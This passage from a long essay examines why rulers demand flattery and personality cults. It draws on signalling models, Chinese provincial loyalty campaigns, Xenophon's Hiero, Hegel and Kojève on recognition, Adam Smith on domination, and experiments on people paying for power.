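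Crabtree and his co-authors reply that a dictator sometimes wants opportunists. He needs people to torture prisoners and seize property, and someone who repeats barefaced lies in public may have few qualms about doing so. Their article opens with a remark attributed to Napoleon, probably wrongly, that "the man who will say anything will do anything". Loyal officials may refuse a cruel order if they think it does the ruler no good, but unscrupulous ones are more likely to steal from him or betray him.

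The ruler therefore wants to tell loyal people from unscrupulous ones, and under some conditions he can. Suppose loyal people are most useful in propaganda and unscrupulous people in the secret police. If each kind also prefers the job that suits it, the ruler can ask for a different amount of flattery for each job, and the candidates will sort themselves. Márquez calls this "a boutique HR department". If everyone wants the same job, the sorting is much harder, because the unscrupulous have a reason to imitate the loyal.

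With these invented numbers, a ruler could separate the two officials in two other ways. The ruler could lower the reward to 1.5, at which only the loyal official will flatter, but few important jobs are worth so little. The ruler could also demand a tribute four times as absurd as the original. The burden of giving it would be 4 for the loyal official and 8 for the unscrupulous one, so at a reward of 7 only the loyal official will flatter.

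That second method assumes that a bigger lie hurts the unscrupulous official more, but he may not care how big the lie is. If the harm to him stays at 2 whatever he has to say, no amount of absurdity will make him stop flattering. At eight times the original absurdity, the harm to the loyal official is 8, which is more than the reward, so only the unscrupulous official keeps flattering. A ruler who keeps raising his demands to find his most loyal supporters could end up with the people who have the least shame.

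### Why the praise keeps growing

Márquez uses the term "flattery inflation" for praise that grows ever more extreme because ordinary praise no longer sets anyone apart. The example shows one way this can happen. When the reward rises from 4 to 7, the sceptic starts to flatter, and the ruler has to demand praise twice as absurd to exclude him again. The ruler learns no more than he did when the reward was 4, but the loyal official now bears twice the burden to show his loyalty.

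Praise can inflate without the ruler doing anything. If three officials all call him a genius and only one can be promoted, one of them has a reason to call him a prophet, and the other two then have to match it. Repetition also makes old praise easier to give. A title that embarrassed people the first time becomes a form of address once everybody uses it, and if the sceptic's discomfort at using it falls from 6 to 3, he will use it for a reward of 4. Crabtree and his co-authors find that dictators need increasingly extreme acts as people get used to the old ones.

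Farrell quotes some of Márquez's examples. In 1975 admirers of Mobutu Sese Seko, the ruler of Zaire, called him a prophet and a messiah, and his interior minister proposed replacing the crucifixes in schools with Mobutu's picture. Kim Jong-il's flatterers said he had learned to teleport so that American satellites could not track him.

Márquez nevertheless counts Mobutu among the rulers whose cults did not work well. He thinks a ruler building a cult has to start with modest demands, raise them slowly, and reward and punish people predictably. Mobutu could not reliably find out what people said about him or punish them for it. A minister's wish to take down crucifixes is therefore weak evidence of how well a cult works outside the cabinet.

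### What Chinese newspapers reveal

The political scientist Victor Shih tested the signalling idea on Chinese provincial leaders in *"Nauseating" Displays of Loyalty* (2008). He studied praise for the Three Represents, a doctrine of Jiang Zemin, who led the Communist Party until 2002. The doctrine holds that the party represents advanced productive forces, advanced culture and the interests of the majority, and it helped reconcile the party's quasi-capitalist policies with socialism. Praising it was less extravagant than claims of teleportation, but the party had adopted rules against personality cults after Mao's death, so a provincial leader who praised Jiang too warmly could still embarrass himself.

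Zeng's *Changing Manners of Displaying Loyalties through Ideological Campaigns in post-Deng China* describes two risks for a leader who flattered his patron extravagantly. His colleagues might despise him as a boot-licker, and a rival faction would be unlikely to take him in if his patron fell. The second risk may distinguish loyal people from opportunists better than the first, because losing the chance to switch factions matters less to someone who never meant to leave his patron than to an opportunist.

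Shih analysed official newspapers from 22 provinces from 2000 to 2004. He found that provinces run by Jiang's protégés were more likely than others to echo the Three Represents campaign, and concluded that such campaigns helped a leader monitor his followers and guard against a coup. The result fits the theory, but Jiang presumably already knew who his protégés were. Their praise was useful to him only if it revealed which of them were wavering, and comparing protégés with everyone else cannot show whether it did.

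Zeng repeated the exercise for 2005 to 2012, when Hu Jintao led the party, using every province-level unit except Shandong. This time the result was the other way round. Hu's protégés were less likely than officials with fewer connections to echo his campaign for the "Scientific Outlook of Development", and Jiang's old followers were less likely to echo either leader. (Jiang had retired by then, so his followers had less reason to promote his doctrine.)

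Zeng's explanation is that Hu's known allies had better ways to show loyalty, such as voting with him in the Central Committee or protecting his family's business interests, while officials without such ties had few other chances to catch his attention. The campaigns had become a way to recruit new followers. Nobody seriously challenged Hu's position, so he also had less need than Jiang to check the loyalty of his existing followers. Deng Xiaoping had picked Jiang suddenly in 1989, and Jiang had no power base of his own. Many people expected him to be a temporary leader.

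If Shih and Zeng are both right, enthusiastic praise came disproportionately from the leader's own men in one period and from comparative strangers in the next, so it would have been a mistake for a leader to read it the same way both times. The change also fits the idea that flattery matters less as a loyalty test when a leader has other evidence of loyalty, but Zeng measured how much praise officials gave, not how much Hu wanted.

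### The pledges to Xi Jinping

Praise for Xi Jinping, who has led the party since 2012, is more personal. In August and September 2017, provincial party secretaries published essays in the *People's Daily* recalling Xi's inspection tours and declaring their support for him. SinoInsider's *All Provincial Leaders Have Now Declared Allegiance to Xi Jinping* counts declarations from all 32 regional leaders. Because every leader took part, Xi could not tell who was loyal from participation alone, though he could still compare who wrote first and what they said.

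Some officials tried to stand out. Li Hongzhong, the party chief of Tianjin, said "If loyalty is not absolute, then it is absolutely not loyalty", which China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, considers perhaps the most innovative formula of its kind. Cai Qi, the party chief of Beijing, also acted. According to China Focus' *Beijing's Game of Thrones*, he committed the city to Xi's plan to strip it down to its core functions, which would mean moving much of its commerce and industry elsewhere. Such a policy is harder to fake than an essay, although the businesses that had to move would have borne more of the burden than Cai did.

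The competition resumed before the party congress of October 2022. China Media Project's *Bending the Knee for Xi* (2022) describes how officials in Guangxi began calling Xi the "pilot of the great revival", and how the governor of neighbouring Guangdong then thanked him repeatedly during a single meeting. In June the minister of propaganda credited Xi with a new leap in adapting Marxism to China. China Media Project's *White Smoke Black Smoke* (2022) argues that the minister's speech was significant as an act of flattery, and calls it a textbook case of *biaotai*, or loyalty signalling. In *Officials vie to offer pledges of loyalty to Chinese President Xi Jinping*, Wang counted at least nine provincial party chiefs who had written long articles praising Xi.

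By October officials were also reciting two set phrases, the "two establishes" and the "two safeguards", which affirm Xi's position at the core of the party. Radio Free Asia's *Regional CCP chiefs pledge loyalty to Xi amid speculation over new leadership* cites analysts who said that reciting them in public had become a key test for his allies. Unlike a newly invented title, a set phrase takes no effort or imagination, so it cannot show who is keenest, but people will notice if someone leaves it out.

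Cai Qi and Li Qiang, the party chief of Shanghai, both made such statements and joined the party's top committee that month. Their flattery may not explain their promotions, because both had worked under Xi in Zhejiang province years earlier, which gave him much better evidence about them than a speech. Grovelling was also weaker evidence of loyalty by 2022 than it had been in Jiang's time. An official who grovelled under Jiang gave up his chances with rival factions, but Xi's faction had since become dominant, so there was less to give up.

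### Rulers who already knew

Márquez first objects to the screening model on the grounds that the men with the most famous cults had little to learn from their subordinates' flattery. Stalin already knew how ruthless his colleagues were, and flattery did not reliably keep out men who were ruthless without being loyal. Lavrenty Beria, who in Márquez's view would have betrayed anyone for an advantage, ended up running the secret police. Stalin's lieutenant Lazar Kaganovich, who invented the word "Stalinism", does seem to fit the model well. He was in awe of Stalin and falsified votes in 1934 to help keep him in office.

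Mao's case fits the model even less well. Lin Biao, his defence minister and one of the chief promoters of his cult in the 1960s, seems to have had no illusions about him and privately called him "old Mao". Mao remained deeply suspicious of the people praising him. Márquez thinks they used the cult mainly as a weapon against rival factions, because it is hard to organise against someone holding up the leader's book. Lin became Mao's official successor in 1969. Two years later he died in a plane crash while fleeing the country, and the party accused him of plotting a coup.

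Márquez's other objection concerns Saparmurat Niyazov of Turkmenistan, the opening example used by Crabtree and his co-authors. According to Forking Paths' *How to Build a Cult of Personality*, Niyazov banned smoking in public so that he would not be tempted, outlawed lip-syncing because it annoyed him, and closed the country's rural hospitals because he said sick people would recover better in the splendour of the capital. The screening model explains why a minister might praise Niyazov to his face, but not why his government put up statues of him that were meant mostly for other people. Márquez also doubts that the people who sat through design meetings for the monuments were promoted for loyalty or a lack of scruples, though he admits that nobody outside the Turkmen elite may know.

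Gurbanguly Berdimuhamedov's career fits the model better. He rose under Niyazov through "flattery and sycophancy", in the words of a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2018), and worshipped him as a living god. He was also in charge of health policy when the rural hospitals closed, so Niyazov had found someone who would both say and do what he wanted. When Niyazov died in 2006, Berdimuhamedov succeeded him. He later moved the Neutrality Monument, with its golden statue of Niyazov, out of the centre of the capital, and he acquired a cult of his own. His devotion seems to have lasted about as long as it was useful to him, but by the time it ended Niyazov no longer needed it.

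The Carnegie commentary suggests that Berdimuhamedov developed a psychological complex during his years as a flatterer, and that this explains why videos celebrating him are so much more absurd than those of other rulers in the region. This is a guess about his psychology based on his television appearances. Still, the screening model leaves out the possibility that people who spend years flattering a ruler come to want flattery themselves.

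### Is there really a dilemma?

The argument so far has assumed that Wintrobe was right about the danger of not knowing what people think. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, agree that repression hides discontent, but add that it makes discontent cheaper to crush, because the security forces are already organised and on the payroll. The paper uses a model to determine which effect is stronger.

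In the model, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows whether the ruler is popular. Crowds always cheer a popular ruler, but they may also cheer an unpopular one out of fear, and this becomes more likely as repression increases. The ruler then decides whether to call out his forces, which always saves him but has a drawback for him. The opposition can overthrow him only if he is unpopular and has not called them out.

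Suppose both sides initially see a 40 per cent chance that the ruler is popular, and the opposition will rise up if it sees more than a 30 per cent chance that he is unpopular. If fear would make crowds cheer an unpopular ruler half the time, the chance that a cheered ruler is popular is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 57 per cent. The table shows this case and two others, again with invented numbers.

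| Repression | Chance that crowds cheer an unpopular ruler | Chance that a cheered ruler is popular | Cost of calling out the forces, as a share of what power is worth to him | What happens after the crowds cheer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 87% | 90% | He does nothing and the opposition stays at home |
| Medium | 50% | 57% | 50% | He does nothing and the opposition rises up |
| High | 90% | 43% | 10% | He calls out the forces and the opposition stays at home |

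In the middle row, the ruler can spend half of what power is worth to him and be safe, or spend nothing and keep power with a probability of 57 per cent. He takes the gamble and sometimes loses power, as Ceaușescu did. In the bottom row, he knows least about whether people like him, but he is safe because he does not rely on their cheers. So Wintrobe's conclusion that more power means more danger does not follow. The most repressive ruler's loss is the money he spends guarding against an uprising that might never have come.

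The opponents of the ruler in the middle row do not believe the cheering either. He would be safer if he could convince them that he was popular. Compulsory praise cannot do that, but an election he might lose can. With these numbers, his best plan is to arrange an election that he always wins if he is popular and wins 57 per cent of the time if he is not. A victory is then just convincing enough to keep his opponents at home, and his chance of keeping power rises from 57 to 82 per cent. But he may lose and have to step down, as Augusto Pinochet of Chile did after a plebiscite in 1988.

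Gehlbach and his co-authors therefore weaken the case that a cult works as a kind of opinion poll. They leave the screening model largely unaffected, because the ruler in their model faces the usual opponents of an unpopular regime, not his own ministers. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* previews more recent work in which the threat comes from the dictator's right-hand man, who may try to replace him.

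That work builds on Egorov and Sonin's earlier paper, *Dictators and Their Viziers*, on why autocrats appoint mediocre people. A capable adviser is better at judging which plotters are likely to succeed, which makes him more dangerous if he considers joining them. Weak rulers protect themselves by choosing loyalty over competence. Demanding flattery might help them do this, because an able person with good prospects elsewhere has more to lose by humiliating himself. The ruler then has to govern with those who remain. *The Dictator Dilemma* (2023) models a ruler who depends on such advisers both to carry out his orders and to report the results. As their reports become less accurate, he loses control over what his government does.

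### Praise for Donald Trump

Several writers have applied these ideas to how American officials talk about Donald Trump. At a cabinet meeting during Trump's first term, Vice President Mike Pence praised him about once every 12 seconds for three minutes. In a 2021 column, Krugman argued that the Republican Party increasingly resembled a dictator's cult, and that absurd claims were useful to Trump's supporters because making them was humiliating. At a cabinet meeting in August 2025, Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff called him the finest candidate in the history of the Nobel Peace Prize. Farrell thinks Witkoff very likely did not believe this. He argues that such remarks prove an official's loyalty to the president because they lower the official's standing with everyone else.

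Márquez suggested in 2020 that the screening model might fit the Trump administration better than Stalin's or Mao's regime. The cults of Stalin and Mao involved millions of ordinary people, whereas the model deals only with officials. Flattering Trump also damaged a person's reputation outside his circle, which tied the flatterer's fate to Trump's. Márquez also thought the officials who flattered Trump most seemed more willing to break other norms. He described all this as idle speculation.

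There are good reasons to doubt the comparison. Crabtree and his co-authors limit their model to dictatorships, and Márquez assumes this is because democracies have less need for people who will carry out repression. An American official who refuses to flatter the president may lose his job, but he can then criticise the president on television. The president can also read opinion polls and election results, so he does not face Wintrobe's dilemma about the public. Farrell concedes that he has heard nothing from the cabinet as ridiculous as the teleportation story, although he adds that Trump's second term was then only seven months old. The theory depends on the officials who praised Trump most being the most loyal, but neither Farrell nor Márquez measured whether they were.

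The lack of fear does help the theory on one point, though. In the example with three officials, the sceptic stays silent when the reward is 4 and joins in when it is 7. If people would lose only their jobs for refusing to flatter, their flattery reveals more about them than it would if they faced prison.

People also use the term "personality cult" to describe Trump's voters. Researchers writing in Scientific American identify a group of cultlike followers by their loyalty and personality traits. The screening model explains little about them, since most voters will never speak to the president or get a job from him.

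### A ruler who enjoys being flattered

The screening model assumes, as Márquez explains, that the dictator cares only about what flattery reveals. If he also enjoyed it, he would find it harder to distinguish people who are both loyal and unscrupulous from people who are merely unscrupulous.

The three officials show one reason why. A ruler who only wants to identify the sceptic can offer a reward of 4. Suppose another ruler gets pleasure worth 3 from each tribute, so he offers 7. The sceptic now joins in, and the ruler receives more praise but learns less from it. He could still identify the sceptic by demanding something twice as absurd, because the sceptic would then stay silent, but the ruler would lose a tribute he enjoyed.

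Enjoying praise can also affect how a ruler interprets what he hears. Both Márquez and Crabtree's group warn that a dictator must not believe his own propaganda. That is much easier for a ruler who finds it tedious than for one who loves praise and would like it to be true. The people around a ruler soon notice if he loves praise. The Greek cities worked out that Nero wanted it, and their delegates got the first appointment of the day.

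A ruler's craving for praise makes flattery less useful as a test of loyalty. A ruler who wanted only to learn who was loyal would keep the rewards for praise low and lose interest once everyone was saying the same thing. If he keeps rewarding praise that everyone gives, he must be getting something else from it. That could still be control, because unanimous chanting can keep opponents from recognizing one another even when the ruler learns nothing from it about who is loyal.

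Neither use of praise explains Nero's prizes very well. Because the cities sent him every prize for the lyre, he could not tell from them which cities were loyal or whether he played well. It is also hard to see how such prizes would have discouraged a conspiracy. The story comes from Suetonius, who wrote about half a century after Nero's death and did not admire him. If the story is true, the most likely explanation is that Nero loved winning.

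## Can forced praise satisfy a craving for recognition?

Nero would have enjoyed his prizes less if he had thought the Greek cities were humouring him. About four centuries earlier, the Athenian writer Xenophon had a tyrant complain about a similar problem in *Hiero*, an imaginary dialogue between the poet Simonides and Hiero, who ruled the Sicilian city of Syracuse in the 470s BC. Hiero had once been a private citizen, and Simonides asks him whether that life or a tyrant's is more pleasant.

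Hiero answers that the tyrant's life is worse in almost every way. He cannot travel to festivals because he would not be safe in the crowd, and he has so much food that he never has an appetite. Simonides suggests that he at least enjoys hearing constant praise and never an insult. Hiero replies that people's silence is no comfort when he knows they think ill of him, and that he gets no pleasure from praise he suspects is flattery. Simonides concedes that praise is sweetest when it comes from people who are free.

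Simonides later argues that it is reasonable for a tyrant to put up with danger for the sake of honour. Everyone stands up when a tyrant approaches and makes way for him in the street, he says. He adds that the love of honour separates humans from animals, and that no human pleasure comes closer to those of the gods than the pleasure of being honoured. Hiero replies that honours from frightened people are as worthless as forced affection. He wants the affection of his favourite, Dailochus, only if Dailochus gives it willingly. He says the people who stand up for him regard him as a criminal, and many of those who bring him gifts hate him and hope the gifts will keep them safe.

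Simonides then asks why no tyrant has ever given up power if being a tyrant is so miserable. Hiero says a tyrant can't, because he could never repay all the people he has robbed or make amends for those he has killed. This explains why a tyrant keeps his bodyguards, but not why he would go on making people stand up in his presence.

### The master and the bondsman

Hiero's objection is about sincerity, so it would disappear if he could be sure that a particular subject really admired him. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel raised a different difficulty in a chapter on lordship and bondage in *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807).

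Hegel begins by claiming that a person becomes fully conscious of himself only when someone else acknowledges him. When two people meet, each feels certain that he is an independent being but needs the other to confirm it. They fight, each threatening the other's life, because each must risk his own to show that he is more than an animal clinging to life.

If one of them dies, the survivor gains nothing, because a corpse cannot acknowledge him. If instead one gives in because he would rather live, he becomes the bondsman and the winner becomes his master. The bondsman then works on things, for instance by growing and cooking food, and the master enjoys them.

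The bondsman now acknowledges the master, but the master doesn't acknowledge him in return. Hegel calls this recognition "one-sided and unequal". The master wanted confirmation from another independent person, but by winning he made that person dependent. The bondsman does better in the long run. He has felt the fear of death and learned discipline, and he can see his own thought and skill in the things he makes, so he comes to have "a mind of his own".

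The Russian-born philosopher Alexandre Kojève lectured on Hegel's book in Paris in the 1930s. In *An Introduction to the Reading of Hegel*, Kojève (1969) argues that every distinctively human desire is ultimately a desire for recognition, or for other people to value what one is. In his account, the master risked his life for recognition but failed to get it, because to win it from a slave "is not to get oneself recognized by a man". *Introduction To the Reading of Alexandre Kojève*, which quotes this remark, adds that Kojève considered mastery "an existential impasse".

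It is doubtful that Hegel meant any of this to describe real rulers. Siep (2014), in *Hegel on the Master-Slave Relation*, notes that some recent scholars deny that the chapter is about social practices or history. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Alexandre Kojève* describes Kojève's version as an original interpretation that draws on Marx and Heidegger. So Hegel's authority does not settle much about tyrants, but the point does not depend on it. Even sincere compliments mean little to a violinist when they come from someone who cannot tell one tune from another.

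Xenophon's tyrant Hiero has this problem too. He says tyrants fear brave, wise and just people and secretly get rid of them, which leaves the dishonest, the self-indulgent and the slavish. He has therefore removed the people whose good opinion would have been worth having.

### Strauss and Kojève on what the tyrant wants

*On Tyranny* (1948), by the political philosopher Leo Strauss, revived interest in Xenophon's dialogue. Kojève replied in the essay "Tyranny and Wisdom", and Strauss answered him. Strauss did not take Hiero's complaints at face value. Hiero himself says that tyrants fear wise men, who might be plotting something, and Simonides is a wise man, so Hiero has a reason to make tyranny sound wretched.

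Strauss and Kojève also disagreed about the ruler's motive. Simonides eventually tells Hiero that Hiero strongly desires to be loved. Strauss thought rulers typically want everyone's love, whatever sort of people they are, while philosophers are content with the respect of a few competent judges. Kojève thought that both want recognition, and that a ruler wants it from everyone he considers capable of giving it. This gives the ruler a reason to increase their number by freeing slaves, emancipating women, and eventually bringing all of humanity into one state of equal citizens. Kojève also allowed that a ruler might simply enjoy carrying out a project, as a child enjoys playing alone with sand on a beach.

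Strauss and Kojève also disagreed about whether a tyrant could get what he wanted. Simonides is optimistic. He says a friendly greeting gives more pleasure when it comes from a ruler, and he advises Hiero to hand out prizes himself and leave punishments to others. Strauss doubted that Xenophon believed this would work, because Xenophon never mentions a real tyrant who was kind and happy. Kojève thought that modern tyrants could succeed. Tangent Group's *On Tyranny*, a review of the book, reports that he considered even Stalinism rational because it would lead to the universal state. The reviewer cannot imagine Hitler or Stalin making Hiero's complaints or taking Simonides's advice.

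The reviewer may be right about Hitler and Stalin, but that would only mean they did not want what Hiero says he wants. Simonides and Kojève both think a ruler should earn recognition by making his subjects better off or freer, and neither suggests ordering them to applaud. A ruler who properly understood his craving for recognition would therefore be led towards reform rather than a personality cult.

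The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama took up Kojève's ideas after the Cold War. In *The End of History and the Last Man*, Fukuyama (1992) calls the wish to be recognised as superior "megalothymia", from *thymos*, a Greek word for the part of the soul that cares about its own worth. Dialog International's *The Last Man / Der letzte Mensch* quotes one of his examples, a tyrant who invades and enslaves a neighbouring people. Another is a concert pianist who wants to be known as the best interpreter of Beethoven. The pianist can get what she wants only if her listeners are free to prefer someone else. The tyrant's victims have no such freedom, and Fukuyama agrees with Hegel that recognition from slaves leaves a master unsatisfied. The concept of megalothymia therefore does not explain how forced praise could satisfy the craving for recognition.

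### Is it pointless to demand praise?

The difficulty that Xenophon and Hegel describe can be turned into an argument against the craving explanation:

1. Recognition satisfies a person only if the people who give it are free to withhold it.
2. People who will suffer if they do not praise a ruler are not free to withhold their praise.
3. Therefore praise that a ruler demands cannot satisfy a craving for recognition.
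4. It is not sensible to seek something by a method that cannot provide it.
5. Therefore demanding praise is not a sensible way to seek recognition.

If this is right, a sensible ruler who demands praise must want it for some other reason. The obvious one is control, since insincere praise can keep people obedient.

A demand for praise can even spoil the praise a ruler would have received without it. Suppose 30 of a ruler's 100 courtiers admire him. If clapping is optional and only his admirers clap, he hears 30 people and can believe all of them. If he orders everyone to clap, he hears 100 people and can no longer tell which 30 mean it.

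The second premise is hard to dispute. The first is weaker, and a defender of the craving explanation can attack it or get around it in three ways.

### Rulers who deceive themselves

To satisfy his craving for recognition, a ruler only needs to believe that people praise him freely, and he may believe this when it is false. Nero did, if the story about the prizes is true. The argument shows only that demanding praise is not sensible, and a ruler may demand it anyway.

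A dictator can easily make this kind of mistake, because officials can issue the threats while he sees only a cheering crowd. Hiero was not fooled. He says he no longer sees any goodwill in his companions' faces, perhaps because he remembered how his friends had behaved before he took power. A ruler who had never been a private citizen could not make that comparison.

Self-deception has limits, though. A ruler who personally orders the punishment of people who clap too quietly will find it hard to believe that the rest are clapping out of love. A ruler who wanted to keep the illusion would leave the threats to his subordinates and would not ask his secret police what people really thought of him. He would also have some reason to prefer believable praise, although a vain enough man might believe even implausible claims, such as that he was his country's best pharmacist.

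### An audience abroad or in the future

A ruler may want the respect of foreigners, other rulers or future generations, whom he cannot threaten. He may make his subjects praise him to impress these audiences, and not care what the subjects themselves think. Forced praise would then be a means of getting recognition that is freely given. On this view, he ultimately wants fame rather than control.

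This also avoids Hegel's difficulty, because a master who gets nothing from his bondsman's respect might still get a great deal from the respect of another master. The outside audience doesn't have to believe the crowd is sincere, either. A visiting president who knows that soldiers herded 100,000 people into a stadium may still be impressed that his host can do it.

Many cults seem badly designed for this purpose. *Domination vs. Persuasion* (Santori, 2025) quotes the theologian Augustine's observation that people who want true glory try not to displease those who judge well. A ruler who cared about his reputation abroad would therefore want dignified monuments and a record of real achievements, and he would stop his officials from making claims that foreign newspapers would mock. His reputation after death is even harder to manage, since he will not be there to protect his statues. A wish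 for fame could explain a great tomb or a city named after the ruler much better than a compulsory portrait in every shop window.

### Rulers who want submission

The first premise also assumes that the ruler wants esteem, when he may want submission. Hiero himself gives a reason to think so. Soon after saying that he wants Dailochus's affection only as a gift, he says that taking something from an unwilling enemy would be "an exquisite pleasure". He explains that a robber enjoys both what he takes and the pain he causes to a man he hates. Later he says that every tyrant knows his subjects are all his enemies. If both remarks are true, Hiero ought to get a good deal of pleasure from making his subjects stand up, though Simonides never points this out.

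For a ruler like this, visible reluctance can make a tribute better. A man who kneels with obvious disgust shows that he has lost and isn't just being polite. Such a ruler would also enjoy a ridiculous slogan more than a plausible one, because it embarrasses the speaker. The Syrian officer who made soldiers recount their dreams may have felt this kind of pleasure, although nobody recorded whether he did.

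A ruler who wants submission also avoids much of Hegel's difficulty. People do not have to recognise his power freely, because a frightened man's obedience is good evidence that the ruler is powerful, even though his praise is poor evidence that the ruler is admirable. Some of the difficulty remains, because humbling a person who would kneel to anybody proves little. A ruler might therefore get more pleasure from the submission of proud people, and might look for others once he had broken them. Fukuyama's tyrant who invades his neighbours would fit this description, but a tyrant who wanted their land would also invade them.

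### Adam Smith on the love of domineering

The Scottish philosopher and economist Adam Smith gave the clearest statement of this motive when he used it to explain slavery. Conversable Economist's *Adam Smith on Those Who Wish to Dominate Others* (2025) reprints the passage from *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Smith thought slave labour was "in the end the dearest of any", though it seems cheap because the owner pays only for the slave's keep. A slave cannot own anything, so he has no reason to work harder than he must, and his owner can get more work out of him only by violence.

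Smith then had to explain why owners kept slaves if free workers would have been cheaper. He answered that "the pride of man makes him love to domineer", and that nothing humiliates a man so much as having to persuade his inferiors. The economists Pack and Dimand discuss a similar example from his lectures, in which mine owners would have gained by freeing their colliers but refused because they loved to dominate.

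Suppose a landowner makes a profit of 80 a year with slaves and would make 100 with free workers. If he knows this and keeps the slaves, he seems to be paying 20 a year for the pleasure of giving orders. This would be good evidence that he wants domination for its own sake, since free workers would do the same work and leave him with more money.

The real evidence is less clear, because an owner who cared only about money might well have kept his slaves. Garrett (2025), in *Gewgaws, Baubles, Frivolous Objects, and Trinkets*, points out that Smith expected owners to prefer slaves only where the law allowed it and the work could "afford it". Smith also recognised that sugar plantations in the West Indies made larger profits than almost any other kind of farming. Slaves made up most of a planter's wealth. If a landowner's slaves would sell for 500 and freeing them would gain him 20 a year, he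 would need 25 years to break even.

Garrett concludes that slavery generally persisted where the love of domineering and financial self-interest reinforced each other. Later events support him. Smith thought slavery could hardly ever be abolished, but in the 1830s Britain abolished it in most of its colonies and paid the owners £20 million in compensation. This suggests the owners' potential financial loss had been a large part of the obstacle. Smith may still have been right that people love to domineer, but slavery does not show that they will usually do so when it loses them money.

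Scholars also disagree about what Smith's masters enjoyed. In *Adam Smith on Vanity, Domination, and History*, Luban (2012) treats the love of domination as a form of vanity, in which people seek esteem by being above others. The political theorist Thomas Lewis similarly argued that people dominate others to be recognized as powerful. Santori thinks that esteem matters little and that the masters enjoyed not having to persuade anyone.

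Santori's main evidence is Smith's distinction between the proud man and the vain man. The proud man is convinced of his own superiority and prefers the company of his inferiors, while the vain man privately doubts his superiority, wants others to confirm it, and seeks out his superiors. Smith attributes domineering to pride. Santori also quotes the earlier writer Bernard Mandeville, who noticed that children love to drag kittens and puppies around the house and put them in whatever position they like. Mandeville called this a love of dominion, which can hardly be a desire for the animals' approval.

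This disagreement matters for personality cults. If Santori is right, a master wants people to do his work without an argument, and he has little reason to make them chant as well. If Lewis is right, chanting is useful to the master because it acknowledges his power. Santori's reading seems too narrow. In his lectures Smith mentioned "a certain desire of having others below one" alongside the pleasure of giving orders, and a bow can satisfy that desire without getting any work done. But Smith was writing about labour rather than personality cults. He also relied on history and his own observation, and it would take experiments to show how many people enjoy power in this way.

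### How each craving would do on the six tests

A ruler who wanted only esteem, and saw his situation as clearly as Hiero does, would stop demanding praise, so he would have no cult to which we could apply the six tests from the first section. The other kinds of ruler would behave differently from one another, and only some of their behaviour would look like a craving on those tests.

| Test | Wants esteem and deceives himself | Wants fame abroad or after his death | Wants submission |
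|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Demand outlasts any threat | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 2. Wants praise in private | Passes | Fails, because a private compliment adds nothing to his fame | Passes, if the speaker has to humble himself |
| 3. Wants it to be sincere | Passes, but avoids checking | Fails for his subjects, though he wants outsiders to mean it | Fails, and may enjoy reluctance |
| 4. Is the audience himself | Passes | Fails | Passes |
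| 5. Will pay for it at a net loss | Passes, but may not notice the loss | Passes, unless the loss would damage his reputation | Passes |
| 6. Demand survives better information about loyalty | Passes | Passes | Passes |

All three kinds of ruler generally pass tests 1, 5 and 6, so those tests can help detect a craving but not identify its kind. The sincerity test is much less reliable, because a ruler who wants submission fails it just as a ruler who wants control does.

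Both rulers would fill a public square with people chanting things they did not believe. They would be easier to tell apart at dinner alone with a minister, where only the ruler who wanted submission would enjoy making the minister grovel.

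## Do people want power and deference for their own sake?

Adam Smith claimed that people love to domineer. Economists have tested claims like this by removing the usual rewards of power or rank and seeing whether people will still pay to have it. If they will, and nobody can reward them for it later, they seem to want it for its own sake. A ruler might want to control other people, to be free from their control, or to have them look up to him, and most of the experiments test only one of these desires.

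### Paying to decide what someone else earns

In *Preferences for Power*, Pikulina and Tergiman (2019) ran an experiment with 288 students at Pennsylvania State University to study control over others. By default, a student and a stranger would each get $12.30. The student could instead pay a fee to set the stranger's earnings anywhere from nothing to $16.30. The fee varied between rounds, up to $2. About 64 per cent of the students paid at least once.

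Some students may have paid to make the stranger richer or poorer, rather than because they liked power. To test this, Pikulina and Tergiman later offered them the same outcomes as fixed packages. For example, a student who had paid $1 and given the stranger $16.30 now had to choose between that result, which left her with $11.30, and $12.30 for each of them. If she had paid because she cared about the stranger's earnings, she should have chosen the same result again. If she switched to $12.30 each, she had been paying to be the person who set the amount.

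Of the 178 students who chose consistently enough to classify, 27.5 per cent paid in the first part and never in the second. On average they were willing to give up $1.08, or about 9 per cent of what they could have had. Another 4.5 per cent cared about both the power and the result, and nearly half never paid a positive fee in either part.

Pikulina and Tergiman also replaced the stranger with a charity. The students could pay to choose from the same range of amounts, but hardly any did, so the attraction was not simply having a choice. Hardly any paid, either, when the fee only made a computer pick the stranger's earnings at random.

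The students who paid for power left the stranger with $9.91 on average, less than the $12.30 he would have had if they had done nothing. Students who cared about the stranger's earnings gave him $16.04.

A follow-up study, *The Allures of Power* (Gidseg, 2025), let people choose how much power to buy. They could spend up to $2, and the more they spent, the further they could move a partner's earnings. In another version, the money bought control over the partner's points, which were worth nothing. Many people spent as much to control the worthless points as to control real earnings, and they often bought more power than they used. For example, someone might pay to be able to change her partner's earnings by $4 and then change them by only $1. Boredom may explain some of this spending, since the game ended immediately for anyone who bought nothing. Pikulina and Tergiman had guarded against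 that by making everyone type something whether they paid or not.

Gidseg also varied how much the partner found out. Some partners learned only that another player had influenced their earnings, while others saw the buyer's instructions and her choice. Buyers paid for power, but they did not pay more when their partner would learn more about it. This is some evidence against the idea that rulers enjoy a cult because it acknowledges their power. However, the partners could not respond to what they learned, so the buyers never saw anyone defer to them.

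Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, ran a much larger test with 1,800 people recruited online in six countries. Each participant first chose repeatedly between two ways of splitting money between two strangers, until the researchers had found two divisions she liked equally. She could then pay to choose between them for two new strangers, or let someone else choose. Her earnings did not depend on which division was chosen, so if she cared only about results, she should have paid nothing.

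The method worked for 1,514 of the participants. Of these, 41.4 per cent would pay to make the choice, 39.8 per cent would pay nothing, and 18.8 per cent would pay to avoid it. On average, those who wanted to choose would pay 8.2 per cent of their earnings from that part of the experiment, or about 14 pence. People who would pay more also tended to think better of strong leaders and army rule, and worse of democracy.

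### Control over others, or freedom from them?

Gomez-Martinez and Herz's participants might have been paying for power over the strangers, or they might just have disliked leaving a decision to someone else. A ruler who refuses to share power could have either motive. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured how much people value being in charge when their own money is also at stake.

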